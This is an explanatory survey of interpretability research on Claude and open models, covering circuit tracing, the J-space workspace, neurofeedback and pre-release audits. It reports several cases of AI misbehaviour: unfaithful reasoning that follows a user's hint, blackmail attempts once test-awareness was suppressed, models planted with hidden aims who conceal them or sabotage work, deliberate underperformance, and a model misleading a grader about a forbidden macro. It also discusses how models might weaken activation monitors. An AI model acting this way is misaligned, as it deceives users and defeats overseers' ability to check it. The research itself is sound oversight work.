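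When the researchers suppressed the features for the final 6, Haiku answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the last digit of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the final 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues advise against reading too much into such patterns.

The same lookup feature is active in text that contains no sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku had to predict the year of publication, 1995. The year before the journal's first volume ends in 9, and adding a volume number that ends in 6 gives a year that ends in 5. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku predicted 1998. So the feature does arithmetic in other contexts too and is not just a memorised response to a plus sign.

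When asked how it got 95, Haiku replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. But the graph for its answer in that conversation had the same features as before. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, while its ability to add came from adjustments to its weights. The explanation therefore doesn't have to match the method. The graph is incomplete, so it can't rule out a carry somewhere in Haiku. But the Llama and Gemma models may also add without carrying, which could explain why Mueller and colleagues had so little success in finding a carry in them.

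A wrong account of addition does little harm, but a misleading chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before its answer, is more worrying for anyone who supervises the model by reading it. Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and told it that the user had got 4. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8. In the graph, this figure came from the user's 4 and the coming multiplication by 5, so Haiku had worked backwards from the hint. When the researchers changed the hint, the chain of thought reached the new answer instead. They already suspected what they would find, however, and an auditor who did not know where to look would have a much harder task.

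### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

Error nodes are one reason tracing fails. The researchers gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled capitals and spelling, and it refused. They could not trace the refusal to its source because almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node. This is a serious weakness for safety work, because people trying to get around a model's safeguards often use strange text, and the transcoder is likely to be least accurate on text unlike its training data.

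The graphs also don't explain the attention patterns, which they take as given. Ameisen and colleagues asked Haiku a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended, and it chose option B, 1945. According to the graph, Haiku chose B because a feature had marked it as correct. The graph left out the interesting part, how Haiku knew that 1945 was correct, because that depended on where the model directed its attention.

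Inactive features can matter too. By default, Haiku declines to answer questions about people, but features for a familiar name such as Michael Jordan suppress the features for declining. A graph of active features leaves out the suppressed ones. The researchers found this suppression by comparing Jordan with an unknown name, Michael Batkin.

People also make mistakes in labelling features. Ameisen and colleagues initially mislabelled the lookup feature for 6 and 9 as a feature for sums ending in 5, based only on examples of text. They found the mistake because they could test addition features on all 10,000 pairs of numbers below 100. Nobody can test features related to refusal or deception on every possible input.

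Finally, the work is slow. Anthropic said in 2025 that understanding the circuits took a few hours of human effort, even for prompts of tens of words. Lindsey and colleagues say that, when the method works, the overall picture is usually clear within one to two hours, although checking it can take longer. Each graph explains one token. At two hours each, tracing every token of a 5,000-token chain of thought would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work. An auditor would trace only the important tokens, but would first have to identify them.

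Lindsey and colleagues are hopeful about using the method in safety audits but warn against exaggerating how ready it is. They say there is a very significant likelihood that it would miss the computation that matters, so a search that finds nothing wrong is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Later work on tracing

The method has since become much easier to use. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced a free library that produces attribution graphs for popular models with public weights, and a website, run by Neuronpedia, where anyone can explore the graphs. According to PyPI's *circuit-tracer* page, the library automates the calculations and lets users set a feature to any value and see how the output changes. It works only with models that already have trained transcoders, and users still annotate the graphs themselves.

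Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* repeats the method on GPT-2 Small, using transcoders and a task that requires the model to pick a number greater than another. Earlier research had worked out a circuit for this task, so Goodfire's researchers could compare the graphs with that circuit, which is impossible for most of Haiku's behaviour.

The graphs did not explain attention, so in 2025 Kamath and colleagues extended them to show which pairs of features cause one token to attend to another. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, call this progress but say the results are usually not simple, because the computation is spread over many attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step).

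The 2026 finding by Arora and colleagues about a model's own neurons may offer a way to avoid the transcoder's reconstruction errors. However, Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoder features did better than neurons on every measure they used. They had set each neuron's weaker activations to zero for that comparison, so the two results may not conflict.

### A model trained to have small circuits

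Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be zero, instead of looking for readable parts in a finished model. After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron has only a few connections, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

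The researchers measured the result on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing a single or double quotation mark to close quoted text. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything outside the circuit was frozen at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary, or dense, models that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

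The circuit for quotation marks has just nine connections. One neuron is active on any opening mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines whether the closing mark is double or single.

Another circuit determines whether a list in the code needs one closing bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and the model treats a high average as a sign that one list is inside another. Gao and colleagues realised that a very long list would dilute this average, and the model did leave out the second bracket in long nested lists. They also made it add an unnecessary bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment earlier in the code. Long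 nested lists also led dense models of similar ability to leave out the second bracket.

The researchers examined only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple. Each took one researcher about a day, which is no quicker than tracing a prompt in Haiku, but the result explains the model's behaviour on a whole task, whereas an attribution graph explains one token.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation, to train and to run, as dense models of comparable ability. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable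 models, and hope at most to reach the level of GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several neurons.

Later research looked at individual weights. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. The dense models compared included Pythia-70m, a small language model with public weights.

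Gao and colleagues also tried to use sparse models to explain dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model, and added "bridges" that translate the activations of each into those of the other. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Explaining everything a leading model does this way would take too much compute to be practical, so they suggest training a bridged sparse model on one narrow but important behaviour, such as deception or refusal.

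## Global workspace theory and neurofeedback applied to language models

Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by one method but described another, so its reports evidently leave out some of what happens inside it. Similarly, people can say which word they are thinking of, but not how their visual system recognises a face. Neuroscience offers two ways to study these limits on self-report in language models. Global workspace theory predicts how a system should handle the information it can report, and neurofeedback tests whether a subject can shift a measure of its own activity.

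### A shared store in the brain

Bernard Baars proposed global workspace theory in 1988. It holds that the brain contains many specialised processes, such as those for vision, language and movement, which run in parallel and largely independently. Most of what they do is unconscious. The brain also has a small shared store, the workspace. When a piece of information enters the workspace, all the specialised processes receive it, including those that produce speech. The person can then talk about it, keep it in mind and use it in an unfamiliar task.

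Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, describe the version of global workspace theory they developed with Jean-Pierre Changeux, in which neurons with long fibres broadcast information across the cortex. This version makes testable predictions. About a quarter of a second after a picture appears, the brain's response should either spread suddenly and persist, which they call ignition, or die away. A picture at the threshold of visibility should trigger ignition on only some trials. The workspace should also have very limited capacity, which would explain why people absorbed in a task can fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit.

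### How the J-space is computed

In July 2026 Anthropic published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026), which describes a search for something like a global workspace in its own models, mainly Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers began with the property that is easiest to measure, which is whether the model can put a representation into words. They looked for directions in the activations that make the model more likely to say a particular word, immediately or later.

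Let h be the residual stream at one layer and token, and h′ the residual stream at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. A small change in h changes h′, and a table of derivatives called a Jacobian gives the size of the effect. The researchers calculated this table for a thousand varied prompts and took the average for each layer:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

scores = W × norm(J × h)

W is the table the model uses to turn its last layer into a score for every token, and "norm" rescales the numbers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, produces a ranked list of words for any activation. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote only the numbers, but the J-lens also listed "thoughts", "halfway" and "done".

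The average is needed because a single prompt can link a direction to the wrong word. In a question about how many legs a web-spinning animal has, strengthening a "spider" direction should make the answer "8" more likely. In most other prompts, it would still make "spider" more likely but have no effect on "8", so averaging across prompts links the direction to "spider".

Every token in the vocabulary has one such direction at each layer, its J-lens vector. There are more tokens than dimensions, so a sum of enough vectors could reproduce any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually 25 at most, in positive amounts. A program splits a given activation into the closest point in the J-space and a remainder. The J-space part accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in activations.

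The researchers can also swap two concepts. If an activation contains 3 units of "spider" and 0.5 of "ant", they set "spider" to 0.5 and "ant" to 3 and leave everything else unchanged.

### Testing for a workspace

When told to think of a sport and name it, Sonnet 4.5 answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby" in its activations, it answered "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because they had chosen the vectors for their effect on the model's words. Reasoning is a better test, since the intermediate steps don't have to appear in the output. The model completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8", but with "6" when the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant". Such swaps produced the answer that matched the new concept for 70% of 50 two-step questions in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and for 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

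The "spider" vector might contain a little of "8", so the researchers also swapped the answers directly to check. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the network, so the model seems to use "spider" before it has computed "8".

Any representation of a spider might have the same effect, so these results don't show that the J-space is special. Gurnee and colleagues therefore derived representations of concepts without the J-lens, split each into its J-space part and the remainder, and swapped the two parts separately.

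| Task | Exchanging the J-space part | Exchanging the remainder | Exchanging the remainder with the J-space held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming an item | 59% | 5% | 0% |
| Two-step questions | 61% | 28% | 6% |

In the naming task, an exchange succeeded if the new item was among the model's five most likely words. For two-step questions, the new answer had to be the most likely word. The J-space part made up only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming task and 10 to 15% in the two-step questions. The remainder had some effect, but most of it disappeared when the researchers held the J-space fixed, so the remainder had apparently worked mostly through the J-space.

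The evidence that many processes can use the same content is more mixed. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the capital, the language and the continent. But across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 exchanges succeeded, and doubling their strength raised this to 101. Exchanges worked best for countries and worst for number words. They failed most often when the original concept was weak in the J-space, perhaps because the model represents that concept in a way the J-lens misses.

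The model's weights also favour the J-space. The MLPs in the middle layers amplify J-lens vectors about ten times as much as random directions. Certain attention heads copy J-space content from token to token. Removing the 1% of heads that did this best changed the most likely next word at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads.

Routine processing mostly bypasses the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then named the language as French and gave "Bonjour" as its word for hello, but when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish. They also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at each token, except those for words the model was about to say. The most extensive version of this removal reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero but hardly affected multiple-choice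 questions or judgements of sentiment. Performance on school arithmetic fell much less when the model wrote out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

To test for ignition, the researchers blended the inputs for two countries in sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___". In the early layers, the J-space activations followed the proportions of the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, they switched sharply to one country or the other. The activations as a whole showed the same pattern, but the switch became sharp somewhat earlier in the J-space.

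Estimates of capacity depend on what one counts. About 25 J-lens vectors are typically active at once, but many correspond to related words. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any moment across all the middle layers, and one or two in any single layer.

### What the result says about consciousness

Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether any of this comes with subjective experience, and they don't claim to have found the whole architecture the theory describes. They found no clearly separate specialised modules, and the broadcast happens within one pass through the layers, without the feedback loops that sustain it in a brain.

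In one of their experiments, removing part of the J-space made the model use flat, mechanical language to describe both its own experience and that of a person opening a letter from a long-lost acquaintance. The J-space therefore affects how the model writes about experience in general, and the result is not evidence that the model has experiences.

For Dehaene and Naccache, being conscious of something just means having it in the workspace, so they attach more importance to the finding and call it a landmark. They still see large differences between Claude and people, since Claude has no body, no lasting memory of events and almost no activity that sustains itself without input. They also objected that an early draft had not demonstrated ignition, and that 25 concepts is far more than the three or four items people can hold in working memory. Anthropic then added the analyses of blended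 countries and word lists. Dehaene and Naccache accept that these point to a limited capacity, but say it is still unclear whether the limits resemble human ones.

The most useful criticism comes from *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Butlin, Shiller and colleagues, four philosophers and researchers who work on AI consciousness. They accept that some representations in these models are available for report and reasoning, but are less sure that shared mechanisms bind them into one stream. They also point out that a workspace in the traditional sense would have to connect specialised modules. The J-lens picks out directions by their effect on later words, so a finding that these directions have unusually wide influence may partly reflect how the researchers chose them. The comparison with the remainder has the same weakness,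 though less so for the two-step questions, where the relevant concept never appears in the model's output.

Butlin and colleagues also doubt that a vocabulary of tokens matches the model's concepts. "Dog", "DOG" and "chien" may all have separate vectors, while "sheepdog" may have none, so counting vectors could give the wrong estimate of capacity. They still consider the results the most significant evidence of consciousness in language models that interpretability research has produced, but they remain highly uncertain about subjective experience.

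Outside replication matters because Anthropic invited these commentaries, and Dehaene and Naccache had helped shape the experiments. The collection also includes a commentary by Neel Nanda, who replicated some of the findings on a model with public weights. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and concludes that the work does not show whether subjective experience is present.

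### Unspoken content in a safety test

The J-lens can reveal things that a model doesn't write, whether or not it tells us anything about consciousness. Gurnee and colleagues used a test in which an AI assistant reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. While Sonnet 4.5 was still reading the emails, the J-lens listed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional".

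The researchers then removed the vectors for "fake", "scenario" and similar words. The share of runs where the model's reasoning described the situation as a test fell from 71% to 3%. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. In most runs the model still refused on ethical grounds, but its good behaviour had depended partly on recognising the test.

The same research suggested a way to train models. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write ethical reflections whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for them. They then tested it, without interruptions, on transcripts in which an agent had fabricated a software bug. Its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing 176 vectors for words such as "ethical" and "truth" raised the score to 0.22, which suggests the training worked mostly by changing what entered the J-space.

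Gurnee and colleagues don't consider the J-lens sufficient for monitoring a model. A harmful behaviour might become as automatic as continuing a Spanish text and so bypass the J-space. A plan might also depend on a concept that has no single-token name.

### Neurofeedback in people and in models

In neurofeedback, a person watches a measure of their own brain activity and tries to change it. In experiments on fear, participants look at pictures of spiders or other frightening things while a computer converts their brain activity into a fear score and shows it on a screen. They can use any mental strategy to lower the score. Someone might imagine a lovable spider, see the score fall, and try the same thing again.

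Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, gave models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families a version of this task. They used sentences in which a narrator describes doing or intending something moral or immoral. To score a sentence of n tokens, they averaged its activations at one layer and measured how far the average lay along a chosen direction u:

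s = u · (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ)/n

They reduced the score to a label, usually 0 or 1, and put up to 256 labelled sentences into the prompt. They didn't tell the model what the labels meant or change its weights, so it could learn only from the examples.

One of the directions best separated moral from immoral sentences. The others were principal components, which are the direction along which the activations vary most, the direction at right angles to it along which they vary next most, and so on. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

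In the reporting task, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence. Llama 3.1 8B improved with more examples and did best on the moral direction. It did better on the early principal components than on the later ones, but its overall performance was well below the theoretical maximum. Li and colleagues conclude that models can report only a small part of their activations.

In the control task, the model had to write a new sentence that would earn a particular label. Li and colleagues measured success with Cohen's d:

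d = (m₁ − m₀)/σ

Here m₁ and m₀ are the average scores when the prompt asked for label 1 and label 0, and σ is the typical spread of scores within each group. If d is 2, the averages are two standard deviations apart. The effect was again largest for the moral direction, and larger for the second principal component than for the 512th. But the control was imprecise, because prompts aimed at other directions usually worked better for shifting an early component than prompts aimed at that component. This would make sense if the model was mainly changing the subject or tone of its sentences, which shifts many directions at once.

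### Reading the text or reading itself

A model can do well at these tasks without access to its own activations. If sentences about stealing get one label and sentences about helping a neighbour get the other, it can spot the pattern by reading, as a person could. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) makes this objection to the earlier experiments, which did not ensure that the model had privileged access, meaning information about its activations that an outside reader of the conversation would lack. In the paper's stricter tests of four open-weight models on three datasets, control was statistically significant only in some settings.

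*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) separates the possible explanations further. A model might choose its sentences using what it can infer about the score from the conversation, or using access to its own activations. It might also process a given sentence differently, regardless of who wrote it. One way to tell these apart is to have another model write the sentences. That model has no access to the activations behind the score, so if its sentences move the score just as far, privileged access isn't needed to explain the result. As the title indicates, the study found limited control.

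To test a model's reports, researchers can change its activations while keeping the text the same. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) did this with Gemma and Llama models, found that the labels the models reported often shifted too, and calls this preliminary evidence of self-monitoring. The wording alone cannot explain the shift, because the text stayed the same. However, changing how a model represents a sentence may simply change how it understands the sentence, which would shift the label without any separate process of self-monitoring.

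Gurnee and colleagues ran a similar test on Sonnet 4.5. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and added the vector for a word such as "lightning" while it read the prompt. The model named the added word in just over half of the trials. When they removed the attention heads that copy J-space content, the success rate fell to 9%. The researchers had written the start of the model's answer, which claimed that it had detected a thought. When they added no vector, the model's most likely answer was "elephant". The test therefore shows that the model can often name an added concept, but not that it can tell whether one has been added.

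They also tested control with the text held constant. When Sonnet 4.5 had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on citrus fruits, "orange" rose to the top of the J-lens. This is weak evidence of control, because just mentioning a concept could have nearly as strong an effect. A test in which the model had to work out 3² − 2 while copying gives better evidence. The J-lens showed "nine" and then "seven", and neither number was in the prompt or the copied text.

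When the model was told not to think about a concept, the concept still entered the J-lens's top five in nearly every trial, across 40 concepts. "Damn" also appeared in 82% of trials, compared with 30% for the same model before its training as an assistant. Gurnee and colleagues tentatively call this a trace of self-monitoring, but they haven't shown that the word results from the failure to suppress the concept rather than from the instruction itself.

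### Consequences for oversight

Changing a model's internal states often changes what it reports, so its reports carry some information about its activations. But they cover only part of the model's internal processing and can be wrong. An auditor can use them as leads but should check them against the activations wherever possible.

Monitors that read activations directly, such as probes, are most trustworthy if the model can't influence the reading except by changing what it is actually doing. Li and colleagues worry that models' ability to monitor and control their own activations could weaken this assumption. So far, researchers have measured only partial control, which depends on the direction and the setting and may come largely from the choice of words. These experiments also told the models what to do, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would shift its activations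 unprompted. Still, a reassuring reading is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if models couldn't influence their activations at all, so it makes sense to combine such monitors with other checks, including reading the chain of thought.

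## Audits of language models before release

Before releasing a language model, developers test how it behaves and look for aims or habits that nobody meant to train into it. Auditors mostly give the model tasks and read its answers, but since 2025 some have also examined its activations. Experiments with deliberately planted faults can show whether methods that examine a model's internals find more than questioning it does. Developers' reports on real audits give some idea of how much the findings affected decisions about the model.

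### The auditing game

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to pursue a hidden aim, then asked four teams to investigate the model. The teams did not know what the aim was or how the model had acquired it.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers trained Haiku, a language model, to pursue a hidden aim of pleasing reward models. A reward model is a program that scores a language model's answers during training, and training then favours the kinds of answer that score well. Reward models make mistakes, so a language model can earn high scores for answers that don't serve the user. The researchers first trained Haiku on text that included invented documents about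 a non-existent University of Oxford paper, which supposedly listed 52 preferences that all reward models share, including one for chocolate in recipes and one against advice to see a doctor. They then trained Haiku to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal that it was doing so. Haiku also acted on preferences outside the 47, so it had apparently learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

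Three of the four teams found the aim. Those three had the model's weights and its training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, and it failed.

The three teams also had documents that described the aim almost outright, so their success is weaker evidence for internal methods than it seems. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that earlier success at this task depended crucially on the training data. They describe a follow-up in which Anthropic replaced the human teams with auditing agents, language models that use tools and investigate on their own. The agents could succeed with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed with one trained on other text. The autoencoder may therefore have worked partly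 by helping the agents find incriminating documents, which an auditor of a real model can't count on existing.

### Comparing tools on 56 models

Finding out which tools work in general takes more than one planted aim. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made 56 versions of a Llama model with 70 billion weights, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations on AI safety or giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise. Half of the models learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from invented documents describing it. The team then trained all of them not to confess, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one, which penalised confessions directly, for the rest.

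The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each run. A run counted as a success if any of the guesses was right.

| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The model's continuations of plain text, from many prompts written by a helper model | 58.0% |
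| The model's guesses at the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Answers whose first words the helper had already written | 51.6% |
| Any of these three tools without the helper | 34.5 to 35.0% |
| Summaries of an earlier automated audit | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's internals. Tools that do helped mainly with models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. For those models, the five internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. For models with the stronger training, they lowered it by between three and four percentage points. Steering towards honesty did the most harm because the steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent then followed false leads.

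In one group of models, the hidden behaviour was scepticism towards AI regulation. The agent found it in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, in 8 with features from a sparse autoencoder, and in 14 with an activation oracle, a tool that answers questions about activations. But it found the behaviour in 15 runs by supplying the first words of many of the model's answers, so an auditor without access to the activations would have done just as well.

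These results depend heavily on the agent. For models that cheated on programming tests, the autoencoder revealed features for the format of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues think that as agents improve, they may make better use of what the tools reveal, so the internal tools may be better than their scores. They also mention a 2025 game in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and black-box access (prompts and answers only) was not enough to identify them.

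The success rates also overstate how useful the agent would be in practice. An auditor with ten guesses about a real model would have to follow up at least nine wrong ones. And because every model in the benchmark has a planted behaviour, the benchmark can't measure how often the agent would wrongly flag a harmless model.

Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, ran a light version of Anthropic's own audit on five variants of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had trained three of the variants to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data, and the other two were harmless. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts. Bowman, who also reviews the results of real audits, reviewed these results without knowing which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above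 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for the harmless models.

The automated auditor alone exposed only one of the three. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two in individual transcripts, but lost that evidence when it averaged its scores and wrote its summary. Bowman found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotaging Anthropic. The experiment suggests that the audit can catch a careless saboteur by its behaviour, but does not show whether it would catch a careful one.

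### Putting activations into sentences

Auditors would find activations more useful if they could read them as text. An activation oracle is a copy of a language model with extra training in answering questions about activations. A researcher takes an activation from the model under audit, gives it to the oracle with a question such as "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?", and reads the answer. Training an oracle takes fairly little computing. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), training on about a million examples took 10 hours on one specialised chip for a model with 8 billion weights and 90 hours on a newer chip for one with 70 billion. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses a more recent method that gives the oracle activations from every layer at once.

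Oracles make many mistakes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their scores by 10%. When they asked one why a model had responded as it did to a request about bypassing electronic locks, it confidently gave an irrelevant explanation about memorable brand names. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites a trial on safety tasks in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. It also reports that an oracle's stated confidence can carry almost no information about whether its answer is right.

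Researchers can reduce some of these errors by sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether a model is in "evaluation or deployment", repeats the question with the options reversed, and averages the results, because the oracle may favour the last option. But a question always contains a hint, and an oracle can produce a plausible answer from the hint without using the activation.

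Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoid the hint with a natural language autoencoder. One copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns an activation into a few paragraphs of text. A second copy, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. The researchers train both copies to make the recovered activation as close to the original as possible. They measure the share of the original's variation that the recovered activation accounts for, as R² does for predictions of a neuron's activity. The finished versions scored 0.6 to 0.8, leaving between a fifth and two fifths of the variation unaccounted for.

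This training goal does not require the text to make sense, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on ordinary summaries, and later checked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations or translating them into French. The scores fell only slightly, so the information seems to be in the meaning of the sentences.

The explanations still contain many false statements. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. General themes were more often right than details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several neighbouring tokens. However, the researchers could check only claims about the text the model was processing, since nobody can look up whether a claim about the model's intentions is true.

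With this tool, agents could find the hidden aim from the 2025 auditing game without access to the model's training data. In a typical successful run, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and found explanations that described the behaviour as a known bias of reward models. A sparse autoencoder trained on the same general text did not reliably help. The tool's success is the best evidence so far that an internal method can replace access to the invented documents that revealed the aim, but it depended on choosing the right layer. A version of the tool trained just before the middle of the network produced explanations that mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through did not. The researchers knew where to look from earlier work, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would have to find the right layer. When agents could search the first-stage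 training text, which contained the invented documents, a plain search did so well that the tool added nothing.

### Test-awareness in Anthropic's system cards

Developers publish a system card with each major model to report how they tested it. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) was the company's first to report tests that used tools from mechanistic interpretability. Much of the internal analysis since then has addressed the problem that a model may recognise a test and behave better in it than in real use. In the blackmail experiment, for example, Sonnet 4.5 began attempting blackmail after researchers removed concepts such as "fake" from its activations.

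The usual method is steering, in which researchers run a model on two matched prompts, only one of which includes a statement that the model is being tested. They take the difference between the activations as a direction for test-awareness, then subtract it from the model's activations during the audit. Nanda cites Anthropic's use of this method on a Claude Sonnet model as a case where a simple technique worked better than complex ones.

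In Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, suppressing test-awareness modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's two possible explanations. The model may really behave worse when test-awareness is absent. Alternatively, test-awareness may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would also be present in real use, and suppressing it would create a fault the model doesn't normally have.

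Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Opus 4.6's responses, turned the activations at each token into a written explanation, and counted a response as test-aware if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. The rate of test-aware responses was low in real conversations, including those Anthropic had flagged as harmful. If Opus generally recognised misuse by suspecting a test, the rate should have been high in the flagged conversations, so the first explanation seems somewhat more likely.

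By the same measurement, more than 5% of responses counted as test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 Opus never mentioned a test in its text. In real coding sessions the rate was 4% (2 of 50), and both sessions were about designing tests. Rare errors can inflate these rates because the measurement uses 50 explanations per response. If one explanation in a thousand referred to a test by mistake, independently of the others, about 5% of responses would count as test-aware. The rates can also be too low, as in the blackmail test, where the measurement found less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because the 50 tokens usually missed the relevant sentences. Comparisons between evaluations are therefore more trustworthy than the percentages themselves.

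The researchers also checked that the measure responds to changes that should affect it. Steering Opus towards test-awareness raised the rate, and steering it away lowered it. Rewriting test prompts to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same in all 11 evaluations they tried, although several of the differences were too small to distinguish from noise.

### What the findings changed

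Anthropic tried activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features in the audit of Opus 4.6. The most useful discovery came from verbalised activations, which are explanations in words of the model's internal activity. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the user's supposed native language long before the model wrote a word of it, and even before the prompt contained any real clue. The researchers therefore suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they later found such examples in the data, which engineers could then correct.

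In another case it made a suspicious behaviour look less deceptive. The researchers rigged a tool to return 492 as the answer to a sum, and Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The activations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before it used the tool and relied on that result. References to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that it had registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported this account.

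Anthropic extended the monitoring to training itself for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4b*, a set of notes on that model's system card, describes an automated pipeline that sampled training transcripts and looked for features linked to deception, test-awareness and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended). In one transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, and added a variable stating that it had used none. The verbalised activations described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, but the model's written text did not mention this.

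There is much less evidence that internal analysis has changed a release decision. In April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 mentioned a test in fewer than 1% of transcripts from its main behavioural audit. But according to allthings.how's account of the system card, suppressing the model's test-awareness increased deception more than in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that the finding needed further work, and released the model before fully resolving it. Opus 4.8 followed in May and mentioned tests more often than its recent predecessors, but *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card* quotes an unchanged assessment that overall alignment risk was "very low".

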